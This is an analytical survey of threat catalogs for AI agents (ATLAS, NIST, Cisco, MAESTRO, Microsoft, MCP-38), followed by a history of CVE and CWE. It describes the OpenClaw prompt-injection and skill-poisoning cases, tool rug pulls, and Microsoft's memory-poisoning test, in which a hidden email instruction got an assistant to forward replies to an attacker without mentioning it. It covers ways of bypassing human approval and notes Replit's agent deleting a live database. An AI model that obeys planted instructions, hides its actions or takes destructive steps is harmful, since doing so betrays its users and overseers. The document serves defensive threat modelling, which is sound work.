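Version 5.0.0, which introduced maturity levels, was also the first edition with a large set of entries for agents. MITRE listed 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, which cover poisoning an agent's context, changing its configuration, discovering its tools and collecting credentials. MITRE developed the agent entries with Zenity, which had already published an open-source matrix of attacks on agents. Zenity says it contributed 14 entries adapted from that matrix.

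MITRE ATLAS and Zenity had worked together before. An earlier case study from Zenity Labs, the company's research arm, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker planted text that made Copilot give a fraudulent answer when a user asked for a supplier's bank details, and did not need to take over an employee's account to do it.

The table shows how ATLAS has grown. The figures for November 2025 come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. In the last row, the technique counts are for the May 2026 release, and the August counts of mitigations and case studies come from EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026).

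| Edition | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | None | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May to August 2026 | 16 | About 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

MITRE added 20 case studies in the four years after the launch and another 24 in the eleven months after September 2025. Much of the recent growth came from the center's joint project with companies. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with more than 20 case studies and 10 mitigations.

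Later additions reflect new ways of using agents. In November 2025 MITRE added AI Agent Clickbait, in which an attacker designs a web page to lure an agent that operates a browser into clicking a button or copying code. In March 2026 it added tool poisoning and the practice of building up a component's reputation before making it malicious. The June additions included a way to control malware through an AI assistant's public web page. The malware prompts the assistant to fetch a page that the attacker controls, then reads its next commands from the reply.

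Some additions to ATLAS were already known in security. In January 2026, MITRE added Escape to Host, which means breaking out of an isolated environment into the computer that runs it. ATT&CK already had this technique, but ATLAS includes it because an attacker can now do it by changing an agent's settings. Such imports let one catalog describe an attack from start to finish, but they make the technique count a poor measure of how many new attacks AI has created.

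### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices. It can act for long periods without supervision. Users extend it with "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that other people write. In early 2026, researchers reported several security problems with it. MITRE (2026) published an investigation on February 9, six days after the last of the four cases it covered.

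In the first case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. Through them, the researcher could read stored credentials for other services, then use the chat window to make the agent run its skills. This gave the researcher full administrator rights inside the container, the isolated environment where the agent ran.

In the second case, researchers placed a skill with a hidden malicious prompt on ClawdHub, a public registry. They exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. Anyone who ran the skill would have let its publisher execute code on their computer.

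The third attack needed the victim to click one link. The malicious page then sent forged requests to the OpenClaw program on the victim's computer, turned off the setting that requires the user's confirmation, broke out of the isolated environment and ran commands on the computer itself. The vulnerability has a conventional identifier, CVE-2026-25253.

In the fourth, the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page and imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to structure its text. The model then called a tool that can run any command. The resulting script added hostile instructions to the agent's future system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending orders from a remote server.

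MITRE matched the steps of each attack to ATLAS techniques and drew the attacks as paths on a single graph. According to *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), the team used this graph to identify the "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, making the agent invoke its tools, and modifying its configuration. A defense placed where many paths meet should block more attacks than one on a single path.

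That holds only if attackers can't avoid these techniques. By MITRE's description, the one-click attack used forged web requests and didn't need to deceive the model, so even perfect protection against prompt injection would not have stopped it. The techniques were common in these four attacks, but "chokepoint" implies that an attacker must use them. MITRE also had no mitigation for modifying the configuration, which it listed as still under investigation.

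The graph also draws on only four cases, so one more attack of the one-click kind could have changed the order of the common techniques. All four came from researchers, so the graph shows which routes researchers found in a popular new product over ten days. MITRE treats maturity as a proxy for the likelihood of a real attack, but a demonstration only shows that an attack can work, and criminals may prefer simpler attacks.

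The investigation was more useful for describing the attacks quickly. Within about two weeks of the first case, OpenClaw's users had a step-by-step breakdown of the attacks, with suggested defenses for most of them. MITRE also reported seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw. That wording is too strong if the seven include imported techniques such as Escape to Host, which MITRE added ten days before the report.

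### Who supplies the cases

Security companies supply a large share of the material on agents. Zenity contributed many of the first agent techniques and several case studies, and it sells protection against those attacks. Trend Micro announced its accepted case study while promoting its risk management product. These companies have the same commercial interest as OWASP's contributors, and their researchers study the systems their customers buy.

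Contributors' commercial interests matter less for ATLAS than for a ranked list. Another team can repeat a published demonstration, and if the attack fails, the entry is wrong no matter who wrote it. The contributors are also more varied than the agent entries alone suggest. The 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank include five banks and a hospital operator, which have to defend AI systems and have little reason to exaggerate the danger. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which attacks people look for than whether the recorded ones work.

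The more serious problem is that the case studies are not a representative sample. An attack reaches ATLAS only if someone notices it, works out how it happened and is willing to describe it. Researchers easily meet these conditions because they planned the attack and want credit for it, but victims often meet none of them. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers submit half of their demonstrations and victims submit one attack in 200. Ten demonstrations and 1,000 real attacks would then produce five case studies each, and the two would look equally common in the catalog.

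For this reason, the number of case studies is not a sound basis for estimating how often a technique occurs. The 57 case studies in ATLAS can show that an attack is possible and how it works. OWASP's 7,714 records are also biased, but there are enough of them to show some patterns.

Companies can also overestimate their coverage. A security team may mark a technique as covered once it has one detection rule, even though an attacker can carry out most techniques in several ways. The center where Sundar directs research studied 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques does not show the depth or quality of a defense. The same is likely true of ATLAS, where a single entry for indirect prompt injection covers an unlimited number of wordings.

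### Attacks that pass between agents

ATLAS still has little coverage of systems in which several agents work together. A March 2026 Cloud Security Alliance note on gaps in ATLAS used counts from an edition that MITRE had already replaced. At the end of that month, MITRE added tool poisoning and three other techniques, so the note is no longer a reliable guide to what is missing.

In the more recent July file, none of the 35 agent entries discussed above is mainly about an attacker who forges or alters messages between agents. OWASP's list for agents has a separate entry for that problem, called insecure inter-agent communication. A few ATLAS entries cover related problems. MITRE notes that a changed configuration affects every agent that shares it, and that a hostile message in a shared chat can influence how an agent later treats other people. An older technique covers prompts that make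 a model copy them into its output, which is one way an instruction can spread from agent to agent.

The gap probably exists because contributors have concentrated on the products that companies use most, such as Copilot and coding assistants, in which one agent serves one person. The admission rule does not explain it, since one successful laboratory experiment is enough for the feasible level. MITRE could fill this part of the gap as soon as someone submits a suitable demonstration.

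Cascading failures are harder to fit in. One agent may misread an invoice, a second may approve it and a third may pay it, all without an attacker. No attacker was involved when Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, either. A catalog of adversary behavior has no natural place for such events, even well-documented ones, because its tactics are adversaries' goals and these events have no adversary.

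## Deriving threats from a model of the system

A catalog of past attacks cannot list one that nobody has tried. ATLAS accepts laboratory demonstrations, so it can include attacks that criminals have not yet used, but someone still has to carry out each attack first. A company designing a new kind of agent has no record of attacks on it to consult, and by the time one exists, thousands of customers may depend on the design. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), building in checks on agents' identities and on the origin of their tools from the start costs much less than adding them after release.

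The alternative is to start from the system. An analyst lists an agent's components and marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted component. The analyst then works out what an attacker could do at each boundary and what would follow. Engineers have long checked aircraft and factories in a similar way, by asking how each part might fail. Since a part can fail without being attacked, the method also covers accidents, which do not fit naturally into ATLAS.

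### Tracing the routes through a small agent

An assistant that handles a small firm's email might have one tool, which reads and sends messages, and one memory store, where it keeps notes between sessions. Its model would then read five kinds of text, and hostile content could enter through any of them.

| Text the model reads | Who could plant something hostile there |
|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | Someone who can change the agent's settings |
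| The user's request | The user, or someone who persuades the user to paste in text |
| The tool's description | The tool's publisher, or someone who takes over the publisher's account |
| Incoming mail, which the tool returns | Anyone who knows the firm's address |
| Notes from memory | Anyone whose text the assistant has saved before |

The model's output can become an answer to the user, a message sent through the tool, or a note in memory. Five entrances and these three exits make 15 routes, which an analyst can check one at a time.

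A stranger who knows the firm's email address at first controls only the incoming mail. A hostile email can make the assistant mislead its user, send a message or save a note. The note is the most serious because the assistant will read it again. The stranger can then influence the assistant through both its mail and its notes, and the note remains after someone deletes the email. An analyst can discover memory poisoning by this reasoning, without having heard of a case.

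Less obviously, a poisoned tool description could tell the assistant to save an instruction to memory, where it would remain after the firm removed the tool. A firm that removes a suspicious tool should therefore check the agent's memory too. Some threats involve no attacker. For example, the assistant might misread an honest email from a supplier and save the wrong account number.

The same exercise helps with choosing defenses. If the assistant can save a note only after its user approves it, all five routes into memory become harder to use.

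### Starting from the attacker

NIST's AI 100-2 applies this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by five criteria: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The type is either predictive, such as a spam filter, or generative, such as a chatbot.

Backdoor poisoning of an image classifier shows how the criteria work together. The attacker adds training images that contain a small pattern, then shows the trained model an image with the same pattern to trigger a wrong answer. The attacker acts during both training and deployment, so the attack usually requires control over both the training data and the later input. The goal is to violate the system's integrity. The attacker may know everything about the model ("white-box"), almost nothing ("black-box"), or something in between. A company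 can use these requirements to set aside attacks that its likely opponents could not carry out.

The hostile email in the earlier example is an attack on a deployed generative system. The attacker must control something the model reads but needs very little knowledge. The attacker's goal is harder to classify, since the same method could leak the firm's mail, falsify a reply or stop the assistant from working. NIST's index therefore lists indirect prompt injection under privacy, integrity and availability with a single identifier, while it gives model poisoning three.

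Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) argue in *Securing AI Systems* that these overlaps make the taxonomy repetitive and less useful to practitioners. Their own guide, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks into eleven types by technical method and records the impact of each separately. Its single entry for prompt injection corresponds to six of NIST's. This is easier to read, but some entries still overlap. The guide has separate entries for model extraction (stealing a model's inner workings) and Rowhammer, a hardware attack that disturbs neighboring cells in a memory chip. Both correspond to NIST's entry for model extraction, because an attacker can use Rowhammer to extract a model.

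NIST's taxonomy leaves ordinary attacks on the computers that run AI to other taxonomies, and it excludes failures that involve no adversary. The 2025 edition has less than a page on agent security.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* also starts from the attacker's goals, but it handles overlap differently, by assigning each technique to one primary objective. It lists 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Prompt injection that passes between agents belongs to goal hijacking, for example, although it can also help an attacker steal data or gain privileges. The primary objective can be hard to guess. Cisco puts detection evasion under supply chain compromise, while acknowledging that evasion helps with nearly every other objective.

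Cisco also includes 25 categories of harmful content, such as hate speech and unauthorized medical advice, because an attacker may use the same prompt injection both to get past a content filter and to steal data. A tester can combine an attack with a content category, for instance by checking whether a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety rules) makes the model write malware. The categories also cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to an honest user.

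### Starting from the parts of an agent

The Cloud Security Alliance published *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), which introduced MAESTRO. MAESTRO divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers. IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling* lists them as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The security and compliance layer applies to the other six.

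A team looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers. In the email assistant, the memory store belongs to the data operations layer and the scaffolding to the agent frameworks layer. A hostile email that becomes a saved note crosses layers, because it has to influence the model before it can corrupt the data. At the evaluation and observability layer, the team has to ask whether the assistant keeps adequate logs, whereas OWASP's Top 10 for agents has no separate entry for missing logs.

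STRIDE is an older alternative to MAESTRO that Microsoft employees developed in the 1990s. Its name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst usually classifies each part of a system as a process, a data store, a data flow or an outside actor, then considers the threats that apply to that type. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security firm Bishop Fox, argues that this doesn't work for agents because an agent can be all four. An agent may also be a trusted insider to one process and a possibly malicious outsider to another. Bishop Fox still expects teams to use both STRIDE and MAESTRO in practice.

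Microsoft started from what agents can do. Bryan, Severi and colleagues list five abilities in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*: acting autonomously, observing an environment, changing it, remembering, and collaborating with other agents. They then looked for ways each could go wrong. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes three sources of evidence: the red team's attacks on the company's own agents, reviews by other Microsoft teams, and interviews with outside developers. Microsoft identified 27 failure modes and sorted them in two ways.

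| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 4, including an agent that puts its objective ahead of people's safety | 6, including a malicious agent that impersonates a trusted one |
| Already present in other AI systems | 7, including hallucinations | 10, including memory poisoning |

All six of the new security failures arise mainly in systems with several agents, where ATLAS has little coverage. Microsoft did not need a real incident to describe one scenario, in which an attacker adds ten agents to a system that decides by consensus and instructs them all to vote the same way.

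In one of the safety scenarios, Bryan and colleagues imagined an agent that must add entries to a database and, when storage runs low, deletes all the existing ones to make room. Microsoft published the scenario in April 2025, three months before Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database. The circumstances were different, but a team that had read it would have had a good reason to deny its agent permission to delete live data.

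MCP-38 covers only the Model Context Protocol, in which servers offer tools to agents. The protocol does not check the tools' free-text descriptions. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, derived their list in four phases:

1. They divided the protocol into four surfaces: user interaction, client, protocol messages and server. For each surface, they asked what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust.
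2. They compared the resulting candidates with both OWASP lists, ATT&CK and earlier research on MCP. They merged candidates that had the same root cause and surface, and split those that had different mechanisms or needed different defenses.
3. They discarded every candidate for which they found no documented success, either in a laboratory or in real use.
4. They grouped the remaining 38 threats by the kind of defense needed.

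After the third phase, the list can't contain an attack that nobody has tried, so it loses the main advantage of working from the system's structure. This phase is meant to avoid speculative entries, which is reasonable, but it could have kept the untested candidates and labeled them, as ATLAS labels its entries by evidence. The comparison in the second phase uses ATT&CK but not ATLAS, so it can't show that existing catalogs miss a threat.

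| Construction | Starting point | What supports an entry | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | System type, life cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | Research literature and expert advice | 23 attack identifiers |
| Microsoft (2025) | The abilities of agents | Red team tests, internal review and interviews | 27 failure modes |
| MAESTRO (2025) | Seven layers of architecture | The analyst's reasoning about a particular system | Varies by system |
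| Cisco (2025) | Attackers' objectives, plus harmful content | Research, red team tests and observed attacks | 112 subtechniques and 25 content categories |
| MCP-38 (2026) | Four surfaces of one protocol | A documented attack | 38 threats |

### Testing a poisoned memory

Microsoft tested one of its failure modes on an email assistant much like the one above. Bryan and colleagues built the assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4o and let it decide what to remember. They sent it one poisoned email that looked like a routine question about software documentation. The sender asked the assistant, in the middle of the email, to remember to quietly forward its future replies about the company's code to an outside address.

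They then sent 30 ordinary emails. Ten needed a reply, and all ten concerned internal code. The assistant forwarded four of the ten to the attacker. It replied to the other six without checking its memory, so it never saw the planted instruction.

The researchers next changed the assistant's standing instructions to tell it to search its memory before answering any email. The attack then succeeded more than 80% of the time. A developer might easily make the same change to improve the assistant's answers.

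The two results make sense if the attack is divided into steps. The assistant has to store the instruction, recall it and obey it, so the chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(recalled) × P(obeyed)

In the first test, recall was the step that failed, and improving it raised the product. Possible defenses follow from the same reasoning. Bryan and colleagues recommend requiring outside approval before the agent saves anything, which lowers the first probability, and checking a memory before the agent acts on it, which lowers the third.

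Ten emails are too few to measure the first rate precisely. With four successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 74%. Newer models may also behave differently from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But even a low rate would matter, because the poison stays in memory and can cause a leak with each relevant email. If each email independently had a 40% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in five emails would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

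The attack was also hard to notice. An early version of the instruction led the assistant to mention the forwarding in its replies, but rewording the instruction stopped this. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly.

Outside researchers have since reported flaws of this kind to Microsoft, whose *Guarding AI memory* (2026) draws on cases from Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. The document's first design principle is to establish what the user intended and where the content came from before saving it.

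### A tool that changes after approval

The "rug pull" in MCP-38 depends on a change over time, which a diagram of components can easily leave out. Shen and colleagues give the example of a developer who installs a calculator tool after a security review. Six months later, an attacker takes over the maintainer's account and edits the tool's description to include instructions for stealing cloud credentials. The agent reads the new description, but the developer never sees it, because current MCP clients don't warn users when a definition changes.

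This threat is hard to place in OWASP's list for agents. It is a supply chain problem because the attacker gets in through an outside component, and it is also goal hijack because the new description redirects the agent. If the agent then uses a legitimate file tool to collect the credentials, it is tool misuse as well, and once the attacker logs in with them, it is also identity and privilege abuse. OWASP's categories mostly describe what goes wrong, but "rug pull" only means that a tool changes after approval, which can happen in many ways and lead to different harms.

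Shen and colleagues classify the rug pull inconsistently. They first write that it falls into several of OWASP's agentic categories, but their crosswalk lists it under only one, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, and they later count it among the threats with no OWASP equivalent. The first account fits their examples best. The crosswalk entry is defensible if threats are categorized by how the attacker gets in, but the claim that it has no OWASP equivalent is too strong.

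Cisco also classifies rug pulls under the supply chain, defining them as the compromise of a registry or one of its mirrors. The MCP-38 entry is broader because it includes a maintainer who deliberately starts collecting users' keys. In that case nobody has compromised anything, and the official registry is distributing exactly what the maintainer published.

These distinctions affect which defenses work. One defense is to "pin" a tool: the client computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved definition, and asks for approval again if the hash changes. This would catch the altered calculator, but it would miss a remote server that began copying its users' data without changing its description. Two attacks under the same heading can therefore need different defenses, even though Shen and colleagues grouped their threats by defense to avoid this problem.

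### Whether the threats are likely

A list derived from a diagram doesn't show how often each attack happens. In the email assistant, a hostile message from a stranger and a poisoned operator instruction each count as an entrance, but far more people can send the message than can poison the instruction. A manager who spent the same amount defending each of the 15 routes would therefore waste money.

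It helps to split the likelihood of a successful attack in two:

P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

A model of the system is little help in estimating the first factor, which depends on what attackers want and what else they could do. Testing can supply the second. Microsoft revised its taxonomy in June 2026 after a year of red team work and reported which failures its testers met most often. The most consistent failure was the bypassing of human approval. Testers flooded reviewers with requests until the reviewers stopped reading them, or broke a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Some attacks began with an outside message and caused serious damage with no human involvement after the agent started. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning were also frequent, often in combination.

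These findings are a better guide than a bare list, but they don't show what criminals will attempt. The demonstrations in ATLAS and NIST's separate tests of agent hijacking have the same limit.

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, connect success rates to a model of the system. They describe an application to a computer program as a set of facts, such as which agents read outside content and which share a memory. They add rules about what an attacker can do next. For the email assistant, a simplified rule might be:

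controls(attacker, memory) ← controls(attacker, mail) and reads(agent, mail) and writes(agent, memory)

If every condition on the right side of a rule is true, the program adds the fact on the left. It repeats this with every rule until it finds no new facts, then draws the results as an attack graph, a map of the routes an attacker could take. Gandhi and colleagues applied the method to a trip planner and an automatic email responder. The graphs included multi-step attacks for stealing data or misleading users.

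They also built a database of attacks on language models that records the model version, success rate and severity for each attack. An analyst could use the success rates to calculate that a route with two independent steps, which work 50% and 80% of the time, would succeed 40% of the time. But the figures will soon be out of date, because each applies to a particular version of a model.

NIST, by contrast, holds that a general catalog shouldn't try to settle the matter. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept because that depends so heavily on the organization and the use. This is sensible for a national standards body, but it gives a small company little help. The company can use the model to find attack routes in its own system, then look at records of real attacks to decide which to close first.

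### How fast the lists grow and age

The number of routes grows quickly with the size of the system. Suppose an agent has *n* tools and *m* memory stores. Each tool adds a description and an output for the model to read, as well as one more place for the model to act. The number of routes is then:

(2 + 2*n* + *m*) × (1 + *n* + *m*)

With one tool and one memory store, this gives the original 15. A second tool raises the total to 28, and ten tools raise it to 276. Published frameworks grow in a similar way. Testing each of Cisco's 112 subtechniques against each of its 25 content categories would require 2,800 tests.

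Publishers limit this growth by deciding where to stop. Cisco leaves out procedures, the exact steps and tools for an attack, because there are too many and they change too fast. Microsoft tells developers to use its taxonomy to think about their own system rather than as a compliance checklist, so a team whose agent has no memory can skip memory poisoning.

Where to stop listing threats is partly a matter of judgment. Cisco counts 14 types of threat to MCP, while Shen and colleagues count 38. The longer list is not necessarily more complete, since it may divide the same attacks into narrower types.

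The choice of categories also affects measurements. Shen and colleagues checked five MCP security products against their list and reported that the products together covered at most 18 of the 38 threats. The categories the paper lists for the individual products add up to only ten. Most of the list is uncovered on either count, but merging several of the entries a product misses would change its score.

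A model can also leave out a component that later becomes important. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy had no dedicated entry for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Attackers can give such an agent instructions that people won't see, using tiny text or buttons placed outside the visible area. The 2026 revision added an entry for these attacks, one of seven new failure modes. If Microsoft kept all the earlier ones, the list now has 34. A year of red-team testing confirmed some of the original predictions, contradicted others, and found failures that nobody had anticipated.

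The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers instead of seven, arranged in three domains. A team that checks each pair of layers for threats now has 45 pairs to check instead of 21, and may have to redo an analysis from 2025 even if its agent hasn't changed.

More often, the analysis isn't updated when the agent changes. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) reports that developers are putting agents into use without up-to-date threat models. It proposes making MAESTRO part of the automated process that tests and releases software. Adding a tool would then trigger a new analysis, but a rug pull would not, because the tool changes without a new release by the team that uses it.

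Catalogs of past attacks also depend on architecture, but less openly. ATLAS seems mostly to reflect products in which one agent serves one person, but its list of techniques doesn't show that assumption. MAESTRO's layers and Microsoft's five abilities are at least stated in advance, so a developer whose agent doesn't fit them can tell where the analysis needs more work.

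## How CVE and CWE were built and what their history teaches

The catalogs for agents are too new for anyone to know how well their designs will last. CVE dates from 1999 and CWE from 2006, so there has been time for early choices to cause problems and for some of the repairs to cause new ones.

### One flaw under three names

In the late 1990s, MITRE was trying to connect the security tools on its own network. Scanners searched its computers for flaws, intrusion detection systems raised alarms when someone seemed to be exploiting one, and public advisories explained the fixes. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes how hard this was when each source named flaws differently. For example, a flaw discovered in 1991 let attackers into a network file system (NFS) by guessing the "handles" that identify its files. It was listed as "nfs-guess" in one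 company's database and "NFS file handle guessing check" in another company's scanner. CERT, a US emergency response center, covered it along with other flaws in an advisory whose title was about patches for SunOS. Someone had to read all three descriptions to learn that they concerned the same flaw.

MITRE also couldn't tell how many NFS flaws existed or which product found the most. One scanner had 13 probes related to NFS, and all 13 cited the same six advisories. A search for NFS returned 20 results in one database and four in another.

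Mann and Christey proposed one public list to which every vendor would match its own entries. Matching *n* databases directly to one another takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, or 45 for ten databases, while matching all ten to a shared list takes only ten. Mann and Christey admitted that this loses some precision, because two databases may share a distinction that the list lacks, but nobody was maintaining the direct crosswalks anyway.

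Each entry would have only a unique name and a description. Mann and Christey left out classification because security tools and researchers describe flaws in different ways. An intrusion detection system records the pattern of an attack, a scanner records the test that finds the flaw, and a researcher may care about the programmer's mistake. Every additional field would give the vendors something else to disagree about. MITRE had already tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected and had given up because nobody had reliable information and testing every version would have taken too much work.

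They also pointed to chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in his periodic table. Chemists needed agreed names before they could find the pattern. The comparison with CVE is not exact, because chemists could test by experiment whether a substance was an element, but no experiment shows whether two coding errors are one vulnerability or two.

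The pair presented the idea at Purdue University in January 1999. According to the CVE Program's *History*, a working group formed and became the 19-member Editorial Board, and the list opened to the public that September with 321 entries. The launch must have come before October 30, the date given by The Daily Swig (2019), because security specialists on a mailing list were already arguing about numbered entries on October 20.

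*The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (Doty, 1999) quotes Marcus Ranum, who called the CVE list a good start but too basic. Ranum's company would have had to add more than 500 of its alerts to CVE before its product could use the names. Doty, who worked for the scanner vendor Internet Security Systems, complained that his customers liked to sort flaws, for instance to see the high-risk ones in file transfer software on Solaris, but CVE had nothing to sort by (quoted in a reply by Aylward, 1999). Royds (1999) objected in the same thread that the Board included no users.

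Doty was right about the list, but vendors could do the sorting in their own products as long as they used the common names. Most of the doubters' customers seem to have wanted that. The CVE Program's *2000 News & Events (Archive)* (2000) reported that 26 developers of databases and tools had declared their products compatible with CVE, or promised to make them so, by October 2000.

### Deciding what counts as one flaw

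Even a bare list needs a rule for when to add a name. In May 1999, a participant in the founding discussions who signed as mike (1999) wrote in *The nomenclature process in other fields* that the group wanted less than a taxonomy, but that the names had to separate similar flaws. Mann and Christey had suggested names more specific than "buffer overflow", a common memory error, and more general than each fault in each program, which still left much undecided.

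Suppose a researcher finds twelve pages of one web application that pass a visitor's text to the database unchecked. Under MITRE's early rule, flaws of the same type in the same versions of a product shared a CVE identifier, so the twelve pages would get one, or two if some first appeared in a later version. Under the program's more recent rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the count depends mainly on whether the flaws are independent, meaning that a developer could fix one and leave another in place. The twelve pages count as one vulnerability if they all call the same faulty function, but can count as twelve if each has its own faulty code.

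A flaw in shared code gets one CVE identifier, however many products contain the code. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, has a single identifier even though the flaw was in Log4j, a logging library used by a huge number of Java products. A flaw in a standard also gets one identifier if nobody can follow the standard safely. If the standard is sound but several companies make their own mistakes in following it, each mistake gets a separate identifier.

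These choices suit different readers. A customer who installs one update for all twelve pages gains little from twelve identifiers, but a company that has to apply twelve separate patches needs to track each one. A researcher may want credit for each discovery.

The choices also make yearly totals hard to interpret. The Linux kernel developers became a CNA in February 2024. They reason that almost any kernel bug might affect security, so they give identifiers to a wide range of ordinary bug fixes. They issued thousands within a year, so part of the rise in CVE records came from this change in counting.

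Mistakes are inevitable when so many people assign identifiers. If two CNAs assign different identifiers to the same flaw, the program marks one as rejected and usually refers readers to the other. It doesn't reuse the rejected identifier, so someone who finds it in an old report can still learn which flaw it referred to.

### From a voting board to hundreds of numbering authorities

At first, the Editorial Board voted on every entry. According to SecAlerts, a new report received a temporary name such as CAN-1999-0345, where "CAN" stood for candidate. If the Board agreed after discussion that it was a vulnerability, the name became CVE-1999-0345.

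The Board's vote was meant to keep the list clean, but it was too slow for the number of submissions. In October 2000 the list had 1,077 entries and about 700 candidates waiting. Tripwire cites a progress report with 2,032 entries in May 2002, when MITRE was receiving 150 to 200 submissions a month. Those totals mean the Board had approved about 50 entries a month since October 2000. Some submissions must have been duplicates, but probably not the two-thirds or more needed to explain the gap. The system was also designed to give each flaw a single name, but the change of prefix gave each one two names in succession.

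The program dropped the vote in 2005, when it had 23 CNAs. A CNA could then assign an identifier without the Board's agreement, but MITRE still published the records. By 2016, researchers were complaining of waits of weeks or months for MITRE to respond. The program responded by recruiting many more CNAs and letting them publish records themselves.

CVE also outgrew its original identifier format, which allowed four digits after the year, or 9,999 flaws a year. In 2014 the CVE Program warned that it might pass that limit before the end of the year, and that products expecting four digits could fail or report the wrong flaw. A designer in 1999 had little reason to expect 10,000 flaws in a year, but could easily have left room for another digit.

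| Date | Records in CVE | Who assigned identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | 321 | MITRE, with the Editorial Board |
| October 2000 | 1,077 | The Board voted on each candidate |
| May 2002 | 2,032 | The Board voted on each candidate |
| 2014 | More than 63,000 | MITRE and a small group of CNAs |
| October 2019 | 124,000 | A growing number of CNAs |
| October 2024 | More than 240,000 | More than 400 CNAs in 40 countries |

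The last row comes from MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*. Most CNAs are software companies that number flaws in their own products, but some are research groups or national response teams. Each CNA belongs to a "Root", an organization that recruits, trains and supervises CNAs. Under the CVE Program's rules, a Root must review a CNA's serious or repeated failures, and the Board may remove the CNA.

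A software company knows its product better than MITRE does and can publish a record on the day it releases a patch. But the company also makes the first decision about whether a problem in its own product is a vulnerability, and it may not want to describe the problem fully. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to a Root, but the appeal takes time.

As a result, the records are uneven. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Brian Fox of Sonatype, a software supply chain company, says people have been working around incomplete and inconsistent records for decades. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP working group on product identifiers, thinks the most important problem is that a large and growing share of new records don't identify the affected software in a machine-readable form.

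That missing field is close to the one MITRE gave up on in 1999. Leaving it out helped vendors agree on a list of 321 flaws, which was short enough for an administrator to read the descriptions. Now that tens of thousands of records are added each year, a company needs a program to match them to the software it owns, and a program can't do this reliably from prose.

### Sorting the mistakes behind the flaws

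CWE grew out of CVE's records. Around 2005, Christey went through the CVE list and produced PLOVER, the Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, which sorted well over a thousand real vulnerabilities into about 290 types. MITRE combined PLOVER with earlier classifications and published the first CWE draft in 2006. CWE had grown to almost 800 types and categories by July 2009, according to its *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (2009).

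MITRE could build a classification this quickly because it already had thousands of named examples. Anyone who doubted a type could look up the flaws listed under it. But a kind of mistake that nobody had publicly reported was less likely to get an entry.

Weaknesses in CWE have four main levels of abstraction, which the family of SQL injection illustrates.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
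|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The broadest kind of mistake, with no parent above it | Improper neutralization (CWE-707): a program fails to make data safe before passing it on |
| Class | A broad mistake that does not depend on a particular language or technology | Injection (CWE-74) |
| Base | A mistake specific enough to suggest how to find and prevent it | SQL injection (CWE-89) |
| Variant | A mistake tied to a particular language, technology or kind of product | SQL injection in Hibernate, a Java database tool (CWE-564) |

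The base level is the most useful for describing a real flaw. A developer who learns that a product has SQL injection knows to use parameterized queries, but "injection" also includes flaws that need other fixes.

MITRE also keeps several views of the same entries. The research view arranges weaknesses from pillars down to variants. The software development view groups them by concepts programmers know, and puts SQL injection (CWE-89) among problems with making data safe. Another view has only about 130 weaknesses, which makes it easier for analysts to label large numbers of CVE records. Other views follow OWASP's web list. CWE-89 keeps its number and definition in all of them, so a team can change how it sorts its flaws without relabeling them, something like what Doty had wanted in 1999.

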